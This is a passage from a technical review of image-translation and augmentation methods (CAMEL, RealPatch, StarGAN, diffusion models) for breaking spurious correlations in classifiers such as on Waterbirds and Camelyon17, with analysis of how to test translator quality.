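Varying λ, the weight on the consistency loss, gives more direct evidence about the loss's effect. On Waterbirds, CAMEL's worst-group accuracy rose from 82.03% at λ = 20 to 83.33% at 50 and 89.06% at 200. With a weak consistency loss, CAMEL was no better than group DRO.

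The paired images also had to match, since accuracy never exceeded 74.22% when Goel and colleagues enforced consistency between different real birds of the same class on different backgrounds. Hand-designed augmentation reached 88.54% at its best λ. None of these figures has an error margin.

The exact form of the loss mattered less. Goel and colleagues kept the CycleGAN images but replaced the loss with each of two earlier consistency losses. Worst-group accuracy fell by 0.83 points with the loss that compares the real image with each translation separately, and by 2.50 points with the one that includes the real image in the average prediction.

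### A rerun with the group objective on its own

In *RealPatch*, Romiti, Inskip and colleagues (2022) tested the group objective without translated images or a consistency loss. They also reran CAMEL with its original code and tested their own method, which applies self-consistency to pairs of real images.

To make a pair, RealPatch extracts features from each image with a pretrained network. It then looks for a similar image with the other attribute value, excluding images whose features make their attribute value too predictable. For a photograph of a smiling woman, the match might be a photograph of a man with a similar pose and expression.

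Each method ran three times, and the table gives average worst-group accuracy with one standard deviation.

| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 55.30 ± 0.65% | 66.88 ± 3.76% |
| Group DRO | 63.43 ± 18.99% | 81.03 ± 1.16% |
| CAMEL's group objective alone | 82.96 ± 1.39% | 83.11 ± 3.65% |
| CAMEL | 81.48 ± 3.94% | 76.82 ± 18.00% |
| Group objective and matched real images | 84.82 ± 0.85% | 84.44 ± 2.53% |

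The group objective alone did at least as well as full CAMEL on both datasets. On CelebA it came within one percentage point of the 83.90% that Goel and colleagues reported for CAMEL, so translation and consistency may have contributed little to that result.

The comparison is not entirely fair to CAMEL. Romiti and colleagues tuned the group objective separately for each run but kept CAMEL's original settings. They also drew new Waterbirds splits and new samples of non-blond women for each run, whereas Goel and colleagues kept the data fixed and changed only the random starting point. CAMEL's standard deviation of 18 points on Waterbirds suggests that at least one run performed very poorly. The rerun is therefore better evidence that CAMEL is sensitive to its settings and data than that translation doesn't help.

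CAMEL's worst-group accuracy also depended on when training stopped. On CelebA, it was 57.96% after the full 50 passes and 81.48% for the version that did best on validation images. A developer would need validation images with group labels to find the better version.

In Romiti and colleagues' sample translations, CycleGAN often removed the bird when changing land to water, which may be one reason for the trouble on Waterbirds. The consistency loss then penalises the classifier for giving different predictions for a bird and an empty lake. The classifier can avoid this penalty only by using some other cue that both images share or by becoming less certain about the real bird.

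Matched real images avoid this problem, but the label can still change within a pair because RealPatch does not require both images to have the same label. On CelebA, where the label was hair colour, it matched in many pairs but not all. Adding these pairs to the group objective raised worst-group accuracy by 1.9 points on CelebA and 1.3 on Waterbirds. These gains are small relative to the spread between runs. However, the options for λ included 0 on both datasets, and a positive value did best on the validation images in every run.

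### Consistency as a requirement

*Model-Based Domain Generalization* (Robey, Pappas and Hassani, 2021) has no group objective, so it separates translation from consistency more cleanly. Its translator, MUNIT, gives each image a randomly chosen style. The method requires the average divergence d between the predictions on an image and its translation to stay below a limit γ, which is 0.025 in the digit experiment.

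The method enforces the limit by adjusting the consistency weight after every training step:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(d − γ))

where η is a small step size. If the predictions differ too much, λ rises and consistency counts for more. Once they agree closely enough, λ falls and the classifier can concentrate on the labels.

Robey and colleagues tested this on coloured digits, where colour is the spurious attribute. The dataset has three versions, in which the correlation between colour and label is +90%, +80% and −90%. The classifier trains on two versions and is tested on the third. Random errors in the labels limit accuracy to 75%. The table gives ordinary accuracy, not worst-group accuracy.

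| Training method | Average over the three tests | Test with reversed correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 36.7% | 10.0% |
| Ordinary training with translated images | 48.3% | 22.5% |
| Consistency loss with a fixed weight | 58.1% | 27.2% |
| Consistency loss with an adjusted weight | 68.5% | 63.5% |

Using translated images as ordinary training data improved results by almost 12 points, but using them for consistency worked better. The adjusted weight's advantage comes from the test with reversed correlation. On the +80% version, the fixed weight did better, at 73.7% against 68.4%. Robey and colleagues also tried using translated images in both the classification loss and the consistency requirement, which reduced the average from 68.5% to 59.0%.

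Colour is easy to change without altering a digit, so these results come from favourable conditions. The same method worked on Camelyon17, a set of about 400,000 tissue images from several hospitals. It reached 94.8% accuracy on images from a hospital outside the training set, compared with 73.3% for ordinary training. The translator had not trained on images from that hospital, but it could vary the colour and brightness of images from the others. A classifier that learns to ignore many such changes may also ignore differences in colour and brightness at a new hospital. The gain was much smaller on satellite images of land use, where accuracy rose from 51.3% to 52.3%.

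## Learned translation compared with hand-designed augmentation

Hand-designed augmentation applies transformations that people have chosen, such as crops, flips and colour changes, to the training images. A few lines of code can vary the colour and brightness of tissue images, as the translator that Robey and colleagues used could. This takes almost no work compared with training a translator, so a translator is worth training only if it gives better results.

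### What a fixed transformation can change

Wiles and colleagues treat both kinds of augmentation as ways to approximate p(x | y, a), the distribution of images x with label y and attribute value a. A translator learns this approximation from training images with attribute labels. In hand-designed augmentation, someone guesses which properties vary and writes transformations that change them. This needs no attribute labels or generator, but it covers only the changes that the designer can think of and express as a formula.

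Four ready-made recipes appear in their benchmark:

- **ImageNet augmentation** crops each image at random and applies colour jitter, a random change to its colours. It is the standard recipe for training on ImageNet, a large general collection of photographs.
- **AugMix** builds three chains of transformations, drawn from a set of 13, and blends the results.
- **RandAugment** applies three transformations in a row, drawn at random from a set of 16.
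- **AutoAugment** follows rules that an automated search found on a different image collection.

Whether any of these weakens a spurious correlation depends on how often it changes the attribute. Suppose a transformation replaces the attribute with a random draw from q(a) in a share r of the images, whatever their label, and leaves it alone in the rest. The new mix of groups is

(1 − r) p_train(y, a) + r p_train(y) q(a)

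Suppose a transformation randomises the background of an image with probability r. With r = 1, bird and background become independent, as they would with a perfect translator. Flipping has r = 0, because a flipped photograph of a gull over the sea still shows a gull over the sea. It therefore leaves bird and background in agreement in 95% of the Waterbirds images. A transformation with r = 0.5 would lower the agreement to 72.5%.

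People can sometimes write a transformation with r close to 1 by hand. Goel and colleagues cite earlier work that removed markings from skin photographs with Photoshop or image-processing tools. A developer who had the outline of every bird in Waterbirds could paste the birds onto new landscapes, as the dataset's creators did. The difference between two hospitals' staining is harder to write down, but a translator can learn it from examples.

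Fixed transformations have an advantage when an attribute value is missing from the training set. A random hue change can turn a red heart blue even if no training image contains blue, whereas a translator trained only on red and green shapes has no blue examples to learn from.

Hand-designed augmentations can also alter the features that determine the label, because most of them act on the whole image. Shifting the colours of a Waterbirds photograph changes the plumage as well as the water, and plumage helps to identify the bird.

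### Six datasets and three kinds of shift

The benchmark compares 19 methods on six datasets. The table gives the attribute correlated with the label in the spurious correlation experiments.

| Dataset | Images | Label | Spurious attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | Drawn hearts, ellipses and squares | Shape | Colour |
| MPI3D | Photographs of objects on a robot arm | Shape | Object colour |
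| Shapes3D | Computer-drawn objects in a room | Shape | Object colour |
| smallNORB | Photographs of toys | Type of toy | Lighting |
| Camelyon17 | Tissue slides | Tumour or no tumour | Hospital |
| iWildCam | Photographs from wildlife cameras | Animal | Camera location |

Five of the 19 methods are plain network architectures, and four are the hand-designed recipes above. One is translation with StarGAN. Wiles and colleagues left out CAMEL's group objective to measure the effect of the translated images alone. Another five methods are domain-generalisation methods, most of which try to make the classifier's internal features independent of the attribute. Two adapt the classifier after a first round of training. The last two start from a representation learned beforehand, either by pretraining on ImageNet or with a network that compresses each image into a short list of numbers.

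They tested these methods under three kinds of shift:

- **Spurious correlation.** The training set contains all the images in which label and attribute agree, plus only N images in which the two are independent. On Camelyon17, the slides with tumours and the slides without them came from different hospitals, apart from those N images.
- **Low-data drift.** Some attribute values have only N training images. On dSprites, for example, the rare value was blue.
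- **Unseen data shift.** The same attribute values have no training images at all.

In their design, all combinations of label and attribute are equally common at test time. They varied N and ran every setting with five random seeds, drawing a new set of rare images for each seed in the first two shifts. They trained more than 85,000 models. Their baseline was a ResNet that already used resampling, so improving on it is a stronger result than improving on ordinary training.

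### No method led under every shift

| Shift | Most consistent | Also helped in many cases |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | StarGAN | ImageNet augmentation, pretraining |
| Low-data drift | Pretraining | StarGAN, ImageNet augmentation, most domain-generalisation methods |
| Unseen data shift | Pretraining and ImageNet augmentation | StarGAN, DANN, the other hand-designed recipes |

DANN is a domain-generalisation method that trains a second network to detect the attribute in the classifier's features, and trains the classifier to prevent that detection.

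The pattern fits what a translator can learn from each training set. Under spurious correlation, every attribute value is common in some part of the training set, so StarGAN can learn red from the hearts and apply it to the squares. Under low-data drift, it has only N images from which to learn the rare value, and under unseen data shift it has none. Training on its images can still make the classifier ignore differences among the known values, which may explain why StarGAN helped at all under unseen data shift.

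The averages hide differences between datasets. On Camelyon17, hand-designed augmentation and DANN did better than pretraining when the test slides came from unseen hospitals, and pretraining didn't help under spurious correlation either. On iWildCam, the best results under unseen data shift came from changing the architecture, to a vision transformer or even a small fully connected network. *OoD Bench* (Ye, 2022), a separate benchmark, similarly finds that most algorithms beat ordinary training on at most one of two kinds of shift, diversity shift and correlation shift.

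The choice of attribute mattered as much as the method. When Wiles and colleagues reversed the dSprites task, so that colour was the label and some shapes were missing from the training set, all the methods reached almost perfect accuracy. Colour is presumably so easy to learn that the classifiers did not rely on shape.

Two further experiments changed the conditions within the low-data setting. Adding random label errors barely changed the ranking. Shrinking the whole training set did change it, because the hand-designed recipes performed poorly with little data while pretraining and StarGAN kept their advantage. This result favours translation, but it is an average over datasets in which the translator often only has to recolour a single object.

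### Colour changes that help and colour changes that harm

The hand-designed recipes other than ImageNet augmentation gave uneven results. To find out why, Wiles and colleagues trained classifiers with one RandAugment transformation at a time, applying it to some images at random, and tested them under unseen data shift.

No transformation gave a strong improvement on every dataset. Inverting the colours helped on dSprites and Shapes3D but hurt on MPI3D, smallNORB and iWildCam. Colour jitter helped on most datasets but hurt on the tissue slides of Camelyon17. It was reportedly essential on Shapes3D and MPI3D, where object colour is the attribute.

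Their explanation is that a transformation helps when it imitates real variation in the attribute, and otherwise uses up some of the network's capacity on changes that never occur. Object colour in Shapes3D is easy to imitate by changing colours at random. Staining also affects colour, but within a narrower range, so a random shift may produce slides that no laboratory would make and may alter shades that help to identify a tumour.

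Colour changes helped on tissue slides in a later study, although the earlier benchmark had found them harmful there. *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts* (Ktena, Wiles and colleagues, 2023) used Camelyon17 again, with a diffusion model that generates slides for a requested diagnosis and, optionally, a requested hospital. The paper's best classifier on an unseen hospital was trained on generated slides with colour augmentation applied on top, and it was 7.7 percentage points more accurate than a classifier trained without any augmentation. The two results may differ because of the strength of the colour changes or the slides to which they were applied, but neither paper tests this directly.

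ImageNet augmentation may also succeed partly because it happens to match the attributes tested. In the experiments on spurious correlation, the attribute was an object's colour on three datasets, lighting on a fourth, and hospital on a fifth, where the differences between hospitals are partly differences in staining. Colour jitter imitates some of these differences, although it wasn't designed for them. It would help much less when the attribute is the background, such as the forest behind a waterbird.

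### Limits of the benchmark

Wiles and colleagues present their results as charts rather than tables. For the first two shifts, the summary charts show the percentage change from the baseline, averaged over datasets and seeds. The chart for unseen data shift shows only ranks from 1 to 19, so a method ranked first may lead by a lot or a little. The benchmark is therefore better evidence of which methods tend to help than of how much they help.

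StarGAN got more tuning than the other methods, which gave it a better chance of a lucky result. The baseline and the hand-designed recipes each had three settings, one for each classifier learning rate, while StarGAN had 12. The caption to the list of settings limits each method to eight models per seed, however, so StarGAN may have used fewer than 12.

The additional tuning probably doesn't explain StarGAN's whole lead. Three of the domain-generalisation methods also had 12 settings, and their gains were limited. Under spurious correlation, trying more settings could also raise accuracy on the biased validation images without improving the test result, so the tuning may have helped less than one would expect from the number of settings.

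StarGAN also used more information than hand-designed augmentation, because it needs the attribute value of every training image, such as the hospital or the background. Hand-designed augmentation doesn't need these values, so it can still be used when nobody has recorded them.

Four of the six datasets show simple objects in controlled scenes, which favours a translator. Wiles and colleagues used a small network, ResNet-18, for those four and ResNet-50 for the other two. These were ordinary choices in 2021, but classifiers today often start from much larger pretrained models. They tested pretraining and StarGAN separately, so their results don't show how much translated images add to a pretrained network. They also didn't combine StarGAN with hand-designed augmentation.

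### Both kinds of augmentation on Waterbirds

CAMEL's Waterbirds experiments fill part of that gap because all their classifiers started from networks pretrained on ImageNet. Goel and colleagues kept CAMEL's losses but replaced the translated images with hand-designed variations from the AugMix pipeline, including rotations, flips and cutout, which blanks out a patch of the image. They then tried both kinds together.

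They measured worst-group accuracy and, for each class, the gap in accuracy between its best and worst groups. The table gives worst-group accuracy for three values of the consistency weight λ, with the larger of the two classes' gaps in brackets.

| Augmentation | λ = 20 | λ = 50 | λ = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-designed | 87.50% (6.95) | 88.54% (6.48) | 79.17% (37.50) |
| Translation | 82.03% (12.50) | 83.33% (10.84) | 89.06% (3.13) |
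| Both | 89.06% (0.21) | 90.62% (1.30) | 53.45% (19.39) |

With both methods at their best settings, translation beat hand-designed augmentation by only 0.52 points on the worst group. Each group of waterbirds in the test set has 642 images, so 0.52 points would be about three images. Translation was clearly better only on the gap, which fell from 6.48 to 3.13 points.

A smaller gap between groups does not always mean higher accuracy. If the class with the largest gap also contains the worst group, the best group in that class reached about 95.0% with hand-designed augmentation and 92.2% with translation. The gap would then have narrowed mainly because the classifier became less accurate on the easier background. A developer might accept this if treating groups equally matters more than making as few errors as possible.

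The figures are also less precise than their two decimal places suggest. The table has no error margins, and in CAMEL's main experiment, with λ = 100, translation alone gave gaps of 0.43 points for landbirds and 1.04 for waterbirds. The same method's results therefore differed by about two points between experiments, while the two kinds of augmentation differed by 3.35. The table also lists a gap of 37.50 points, which can't be right as printed, because no gap could exceed 20.83 points if the worst group reached 79.17%.

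The two kinds of augmentation differ more clearly in their response to λ, the weight on the consistency loss. At λ = 20 and λ = 50, hand-designed augmentation was more than five points ahead. At λ = 200, its worst-group accuracy fell by nine points, while translation reached its best result. A consistency loss on flipped images penalizes the classifier for giving different answers for a gull and its mirror image. A classifier that uses only the sea already gives the same answer for both, so raising the penalty doesn't discourage it from using the background. Where the transformations change the plumage, a heavy penalty discourages the classifier from using real evidence about the bird. Translation changes the background and should leave the bird the same, so a strong penalty on translated pairs discourages the classifier from relying on the background.

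Rotations and flips probably helped so much, even though they leave the background in place, because the 56 waterbirds on land are harder to memorise when each photograph is rotated, cropped or partly hidden. Translated images may help partly for the same reason. When Goel and colleagues added CAMEL's consistency loss to group DRO, the difference between training and validation loss became much smaller on landbirds on water, a group of 184 training images.

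The consistency loss doesn't depend on translation. With hand-designed augmentation, replacing it with two earlier versions lowered worst-group accuracy by 1.04 and 2.08 points, similar to the drops with translated images.

Using both kinds of augmentation gave the best worst-group accuracy, 90.62%, about 1.6 points above translation alone. It worked at lower consistency weights and failed badly at λ = 200, so a developer who adds hand-designed transformations to a translator should retune λ.

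### Evidence from medical images

Ktena and colleagues also examined both overall accuracy and the gap between groups, using skin photographs. They trained classifiers to recognise 27 skin conditions, then measured how often the classifiers detected the four high-risk ones, such as melanoma, and how much this rate differed between male and female patients. They made the training data more biased by limiting the less common sex to at most 1,000 images in one version and 100 in another.

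Combining RandAugment with ImageNet augmentation improved detection in every test but widened the difference between the sexes. RandAugment alone helped on patients from the original population but not on those from a different country. These transformations make the classifier more robust in general, but they don't target the group that needs the improvement.

Generated images with a chosen diagnosis and sex did better on both measures. In the more biased version, they improved detection over the baseline by 27.3% on the original population and by 63.5% on images of Australian patients. They also made the difference between the sexes on the Australian images 7.5 times smaller.

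These gains overstate the advantage of learned augmentation, because the diffusion model had also trained on unlabelled images from the other populations, including the Australian one, while the classifiers with hand-designed augmentation had not. The generator also made new pictures from a description instead of translating existing ones. The comparison supports the narrower claim that choosing the attribute distribution can reduce a difference between groups that general-purpose transformations leave in place or make worse.

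### When the problem is too little data

Generated images have a weaker record when they are used only to enlarge a training set. Zhang, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Synthetic Data Generation in Specialized Data-Scarce Domains*, compared seven generative methods with AugMix on five tasks, such as detecting head injuries in photographs of simulated disasters. They had 362 images of 211 actors and medical manikins with simulated injuries, and expanded each training set to 2,000 images per class. None of the seven methods beat AugMix on all five tasks.

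In one set of experiments with ResNet-50 classifiers trained end to end, the three generators that modify existing photographs averaged 3.8 to 6.7 points above AugMix across the five tasks, while the four that create new pictures averaged 2.2 to 13.7 points below it. Translation also modifies existing photographs, so this is mildly encouraging. However, the highest average depends on a 32.6-point gain on one task, and the validation set for each task contained only about 63 subjects.

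A larger test on photographs of welds favoured AugMix more clearly. Zhang and colleagues gave each method 500 real images per class and expanded them to 2,000. AugMix reached 80.46% macro-recall, which is the share of images identified correctly in each class, averaged over the two classes. The five generative methods reached between 75.41% and 77.79%. A classifier trained on 2,000 real images per class without augmentation reached 77.48%.

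None of these experiments involved a known spurious attribute, so the generators had no particular correlation to break. They show that a fixed transformation can be a strong baseline when the training set lacks variety in general. The two kinds of augmentation could also complement each other, as on Waterbirds. The team selected about 50 good images from each of five generators and applied AugMix to the real and generated images together. Several combinations beat AugMix alone, though not on every task.

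Hand-designed augmentation works best when a formula can describe the change. *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025) reports that, in the RobustBench public ranking of resistance to image corruptions such as noise and blur, the leading models use only rule-based augmentation. These corruptions are easy to code directly, so a learned generator has little to add.

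### Which method to try first

Wiles and colleagues recommend trying hand-designed augmentation first, provided the transformations imitate part of the real variation between images. If that doesn't help and the attribute is recorded, they suggest training a translator. They recommend pretraining in general, despite its failures on the tissue slides and wildlife photographs. They expect little from domain-generalisation and adaptive methods, though DANN was the best of these.

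One practical way to choose hand-designed transformations without trying every combination is to add them one at a time and measure accuracy on each group in a validation set where label and attribute are not correlated. A mild colour change may be enough to handle a colour difference between hospitals. None of the standard transformations replaces the landscape backgrounds in Waterbirds, so a developer has more reason to train a translator there. The results from CAMEL suggest keeping the rotations and flips as well.

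## How generator quality limits the benefit, and how to test it

A developer who trains a translator still has to check whether its images are good enough. According to Wiles and colleagues, the quality of the learned generator limits how much learned augmentation can help. This follows from their model, but they did not score their translators to measure the relationship.

Goel and colleagues come closer to measuring the effect of generator quality. They tried three GANs with ordinary training on Waterbirds, and worst-group accuracy varied by almost 14 points across them. Average accuracy ranged only from 90.28% to 91.75%, so a developer who checked only the average would have seen almost no difference between the generators.

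### How far generated images can mislead training

Let R(f) be the average loss of a classifier f on true images with the balanced mix of groups that the developer wants, and let R_gen(f) be its average loss on generated images. The training mixture has a synthetic share α, and resampling has already balanced the real part. The loss on the mixture, R_mix(f), then differs from R(f) only through the generated part:

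R_mix(f) − R(f) = α (R_gen(f) − R(f))

Suppose the loss always lies between 0 and 1, as it does when it simply counts errors. The difference in brackets is then at most d, the total variation distance between the generated and the true labelled images. This distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of labelled images. It is 0 when the distributions match and 1 when they have nothing in common. Therefore

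|R_mix(f) − R(f)| ≤ αd

With α = 0.5 and d = 0.1, a classifier's error rate on the mixture is within 5 percentage points of its true error rate. Training could still produce a classifier whose true error rate is 10 points higher than that of the best one available, if the mixture understates the error of the trained classifier by 5 points and overstates the error of the best one by 5 points.

The same bound holds within each group, using that group's own distance. Suppose a translator is perfect for three of four equally sized groups and completely wrong for the fourth, waterbirds on land. The distance is 0.25 for the whole set but 1 for that group. At α = 0.5, the average error rate can be off by 12.5 percentage points and the group's by 50. Tests of a translator should therefore report each group separately.

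The bound is zero at α = 0, but resampling alone may still be worse than adding generated images. The calculation assumes an unlimited supply of real images, whereas Waterbirds has only 56 training photographs of waterbirds on land. Generated images can reduce overfitting to those 56, but can add an error of up to αd.

### Detectable differences that do no harm

The bound is often far too pessimistic. Suppose a generator adds the same faint pattern to every image, changing pixels by only one brightness level, and no camera produces that pattern. The distributions of generated and real images then don't overlap, so d = 1 and the bound is useless at α = 1. But if the birds, backgrounds and labels are correct, a classifier trained on these images could work just as well on real photographs. The pattern is a problem only if it helps predict the label, as it can when real and generated images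 have different mixes of groups.

A developer can look for such differences by training a classifier to tell real images from generated ones. If it reaches accuracy A on new images, half of them real, then d is at least 2A − 1. For example, an accuracy of 95% means d is at least 0.90. An accuracy of 50% doesn't prove that d is small, because a better classifier might find a difference.

This test should compare images within one group. Otherwise the classifier could tell the sets apart by their mix of groups, since a rebalanced set contains many more waterbirds on land than the original. Repeating the test after slightly blurring both sets also helps. If accuracy drops from 95% to 55%, most of the detectable difference was in fine pixel patterns. If it stays at 95%, the translator is probably getting something larger wrong, such as the colours or the outline of the bird.

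### Failed swaps

A translator can leave the old background in place. Suppose this happens in a fraction δ of the images, whatever their class or target. The share of images in class y that show attribute value a is then

(1 − δ) q(a) + δ p_train(a | y)

The term with q(a) is the same for both classes, so it cancels when we compare them. In the original Waterbirds images, 95% of landbirds and 5% of waterbirds are on land, a difference of 0.90. After translation the difference is 0.90δ, which is 0.27 at δ = 0.3.

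With evenly split targets, 63.5% of landbirds and 36.5% of waterbirds would then be on land. A classifier that used only the background would be right on 63.5% of the training images, compared with 95% before. The set would still contain about 406 waterbirds on land per pass, seven times the original number, instead of the intended 556. Failed swaps therefore reduce the benefit gradually.

Failed swaps do more damage to methods that rely on recorded groups. At δ = 0.3, about 28% of the images recorded as waterbirds on land would still show water, and group DRO would count their losses towards the wrong group. CAMEL's consistency loss would also have little effect on these images, because the two versions of the bird would look almost the same and a classifier that relied on the background would give them the same prediction.

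To measure swap success, a developer can train an attribute classifier on real images, with equal numbers from every group, and apply it to the translated images. The developer should count only images whose target value differs from the original. With an even split, half of all images already have the target value, and including them would make a 30% failure rate appear as 15%.

The developer should also measure each direction of the swap separately. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, StarGAN made skin too pale when adding paleness but barely removed paleness. If water-to-land swaps failed 30% of the time and land-to-water swaps always worked, the difference between the classes would be 0.135. A single average would not show that almost all the failures involved waterbirds.

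### Changed labels

If the translator changes the bird, the resulting image has the wrong label. A classifier can tolerate many of these errors if they occur equally often in every group. For example, suppose the classes are balanced and the translator turns 10% of each into the other. Then 90% of the images that show a waterbird are labeled "waterbird", so "waterbird" is still the best prediction for them.

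Unbalanced classes leave less room for translator error. If the translator turns 10% of the 1,113 waterbirds into landbirds and 10% of the 3,682 landbirds into waterbirds, about 1,002 images show a correctly labelled waterbird and 368 show a waterbird labelled "landbird". Only 73% of the images that show a waterbird then have the right label. In general, the right label remains more common than the wrong one as long as the error rate ε is below the rarer class's share of the images, which is 23% in Waterbirds.

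Generator errors do more harm when they all fall in a rare group. An error rate of 5% means 240 wrong labels in a pass of 4,795 images. Spread evenly, they affect about 28 of the 556 waterbirds that should appear on land. If they all fall in that group, 43% of its images show landbirds, leaving only 316 true examples of waterbirds on land. Group DRO may add to the harm by giving these images extra weight, which could train the classifier to label landbirds on land as waterbirds.

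If the generator erases the bird, the original correlation can return without changing any of the recorded totals. In the sample translations that Romiti and colleagues examined, CycleGAN often removed the bird when changing land to water. If it always did so, and the targets were evenly split between land and water, waterbirds would still make up 23% of the images recorded as water, as intended. But 1,777 of those images would be water scenes with no bird, nearly all labelled "landbird". Among the water images with a visible bird, 85% would be waterbirds, so the classifier could still use water as evidence of a waterbird.

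A label classifier trained on group-balanced real images can estimate how often such changes happen, but its own mistakes need correcting. Let s be the share of real waterbirds on land that it calls waterbirds, t the share of real landbirds on land that it calls waterbirds, and o the share of waterbirds translated to land that it calls waterbirds. If every changed image shows a landbird, then

o = (1 − ε) s + εt, so ε = (s − o) / (s − t)

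With s = 0.90, t = 0.05 and o = 0.80, the estimated error rate is about 12%, compared with 20% if the classifier's mistakes are ignored. The correction assumes that the classifier makes mistakes at the same rate on translated images as on real ones, but blurring or other artefacts could change that rate.

Rasal, Kori and colleagues (2025) ran a test of this kind on handwritten digits in *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction*. They changed each digit's slant and used a pretrained classifier to check that the digit stayed the same. VCI, an earlier model, set the slant accurately, but the classifier recognised the right digit in only 90.04% of its images. One of the paper's own models reached 99.84%. They measured the slant with a fixed formula, which helps because it cannot learn a correlation between digit and slant from the data.

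### Human review

People can catch errors that both classifiers miss, such as a bird with two heads or a lesion whose edge has disappeared. Reviewers should label each image's class and attribute without seeing the recorded values. Including some real images shows how often the reviewers are wrong.

If a reviewer finds no errors in n randomly chosen images, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. After 100 images without an error, the rate could still be 3%. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 images, all free of errors. To get the same assurance for rare groups, the developer needs a sample of this size from each one.

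Goel and colleagues chose their CelebA translator by eye, using translations of training images. This was sensible, since the classifier would train on those translations, but they give no error rates. A general impression of quality can rule out a collapsed translator, but it can't distinguish a 2% label error rate from a 10% one.

### Why a judge trained on biased images misleads

A label classifier trained on the original Waterbirds images would give the wrong ranking of translators. The ordinary classifier that Goel and colleagues trained recognises 94.95% of real waterbirds on water and 72.71% of those on land. If we used it to judge waterbirds translated from water to land, a perfect translator would appear to preserve the label in only 73% of images, while one that returned every photograph unchanged would score 95%.

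Monteiro, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) warn about this problem in *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models*. Translated images are a type of counterfactual image, which shows what a photograph would have looked like with a different attribute value. To break the correlation, the researchers draw each attribute value independently, according to how common it is overall, and then pick a real image with that combination of values. In Waterbirds, they would draw the bird and the background separately, then choose a matching photograph.

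Others do not always take this precaution. *Benchmarking Counterfactual Image Generation* (2024) and *Causal-Adapter* (2025) both describe judges trained on the observed data. These judges' scores are hard to interpret when the observed attributes are correlated.

The judge's training images can't be balanced if a combination never occurs, such as a malignant lesion with a coloured bandage, so a specialist would have to review those translations instead of the judge. If a combination is rare, the judge may memorise the few examples it has. To guard against this, the developer can split the real images in two, train the judge on one half and apply it to translations of the other. The judge should also be a separate network from the translator's discriminator, because the translator was optimised against that discriminator.

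### Lost detail and too little variety

An image translator may preserve a bird's class but blur its plumage. The classifier then learns from shape and colour instead of feather detail. The loss of detail matters most when the label depends on fine structure, as it does in tissue slides, and when the classifier trains only on translated images.

One way to isolate this fault is to translate each image to the attribute value it already has. Monteiro and colleagues measure the distance between the original image and its translation, which they call composition. It should be zero because nothing needed to change. They suggest repeating the translation several times in a row to make the translator's typical damage easier to see.

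A small tumour contributes little to a pixel distance, so it helps to run the label classifier on these images as well. If the classifier recognises 92% of the originals but only 85% of the translations, the translator is removing detail that the classifier needs. The drop can't come from the background, which is the same in both sets.

Too little variety is harder to notice because each image can look correct on its own. A translator that put the same forest behind every bird would still have a perfect swap success rate.

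Goel and colleagues' Waterbirds translators had very little variety to learn from. They trained one translator per class for 4,000 passes, using 56 images from each of one class's two groups and 184 from each of the other's. (Their appendix assigns the 56 to landbirds, but this must be a slip, since the training set has only 56 waterbirds on land.)

A developer can reveal this fault by training an attribute classifier on translated images and testing it on real ones, the reverse of the usual test. A classifier that has learned "land" from a single forest will often fail on real images of bamboo. Comparing its accuracy with that of a classifier trained on the same number of real images shows how much the translator has left out.

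### Information hidden by the reconstruction loss

*CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler, 2017) showed that a generator can hide information in the translated image and use it to restore the original when translating back.

Chu and colleagues trained CycleGAN on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. One photograph showed a white roof with a pattern of black dots. The generated map showed the roof as plain grey, but translating the map back into a photograph restored the dots exactly. When they increased the contrast of the map, faint patterns appeared in areas that had looked empty.

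They then added random noise to the maps before converting them back to photographs. Noise with a standard deviation of only three brightness levels out of 256 changed the reconstructed photographs almost as much as stronger noise did. JPEG compression also destroyed the reconstruction. Smooth noise, which varies slowly across the image, had little effect. Most of the information was therefore in a weak, fine-grained signal that people can't see.

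Chu and colleagues attribute this to the difference in detail between photographs and maps. Many photographs could correspond to the same map, so a map alone can't determine the colour of a roof or the position of a tree. The reconstruction loss still requires the generator to restore these details, which it can do only by hiding them in the map.

Changing a background poses the same problem, because the shape of the original waves is not visible in the new forest. A low reconstruction loss may therefore mean that the generator has hidden traces of the original background in the new image. A classifier could use these traces as a cue to the label. Chu and colleagues did not train classifiers on translated images, and it is unclear how often classifiers do this in practice.

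Two tests can help:

- Compress the translated image before translating it back. If the reconstruction becomes much worse, the translator was hiding information.
- Train a network to predict the original background from the translated image. All the images should have the same class and target, with equal numbers from each original background. Accuracy well above 50% means that traces of the original remain.

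The class must be the same because the bird itself is evidence of the original background. Compressing or adding noise to every training image, real and translated, might remove the traces. The developer should then repeat the second test, since a signal too damaged to restore the waves could still be enough to distinguish land from water.

StarGAN v2 should have less need to hide information, because it receives a style code from the original photograph when it translates the image back. Chu and colleagues propose a similar remedy for CycleGAN, an extra image channel to hold the missing details, but leave it to future work.

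### Scores from research on counterfactual images

Monteiro and colleagues combine composition with two other measures. Effectiveness is swap success when measured on the attribute meant to change, and label preservation when measured on the label. Reversibility is the distance between an original image and the image produced by translating it to another attribute value and back.

None of these is enough alone. As *Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* (2024) points out, a model that always returns its input would score perfectly on composition and reversibility. Rasal and colleagues came close to this case when they tested diffusion models that change one handwritten digit into another. The table gives pixel distances in hundredths, where lower is better. The guidance setting controls how strongly the target steers the result.

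| Model | Composition | Swap success | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffSCM | 0.41 | 17.02% | 1.31 |
| Semantic model, guidance 1.5 | 0.34 | 97.46% | 2.53 |
| Semantic model, guidance 3 | 1.20 | 99.90% | 3.17 |

DiffSCM, an earlier model, had the best reversibility because it usually failed to change the digit. Stronger guidance made the semantic model's swaps slightly more successful but preserved less of the original image. Weaker guidance may be better for rebalancing, because failed swaps in 2.5% of images would leave a difference of only about 0.02 between the classes in Waterbirds, while lost detail would affect every image.

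Reversibility also assumes that the original image is recoverable. Monteiro and colleagues note that this is usually hard to establish, and it is plainly false for a replaced landscape. *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025) leaves out composition because guidance makes it ill-defined. Composition would also be misleading for a translator designed to draw a new forest each time.

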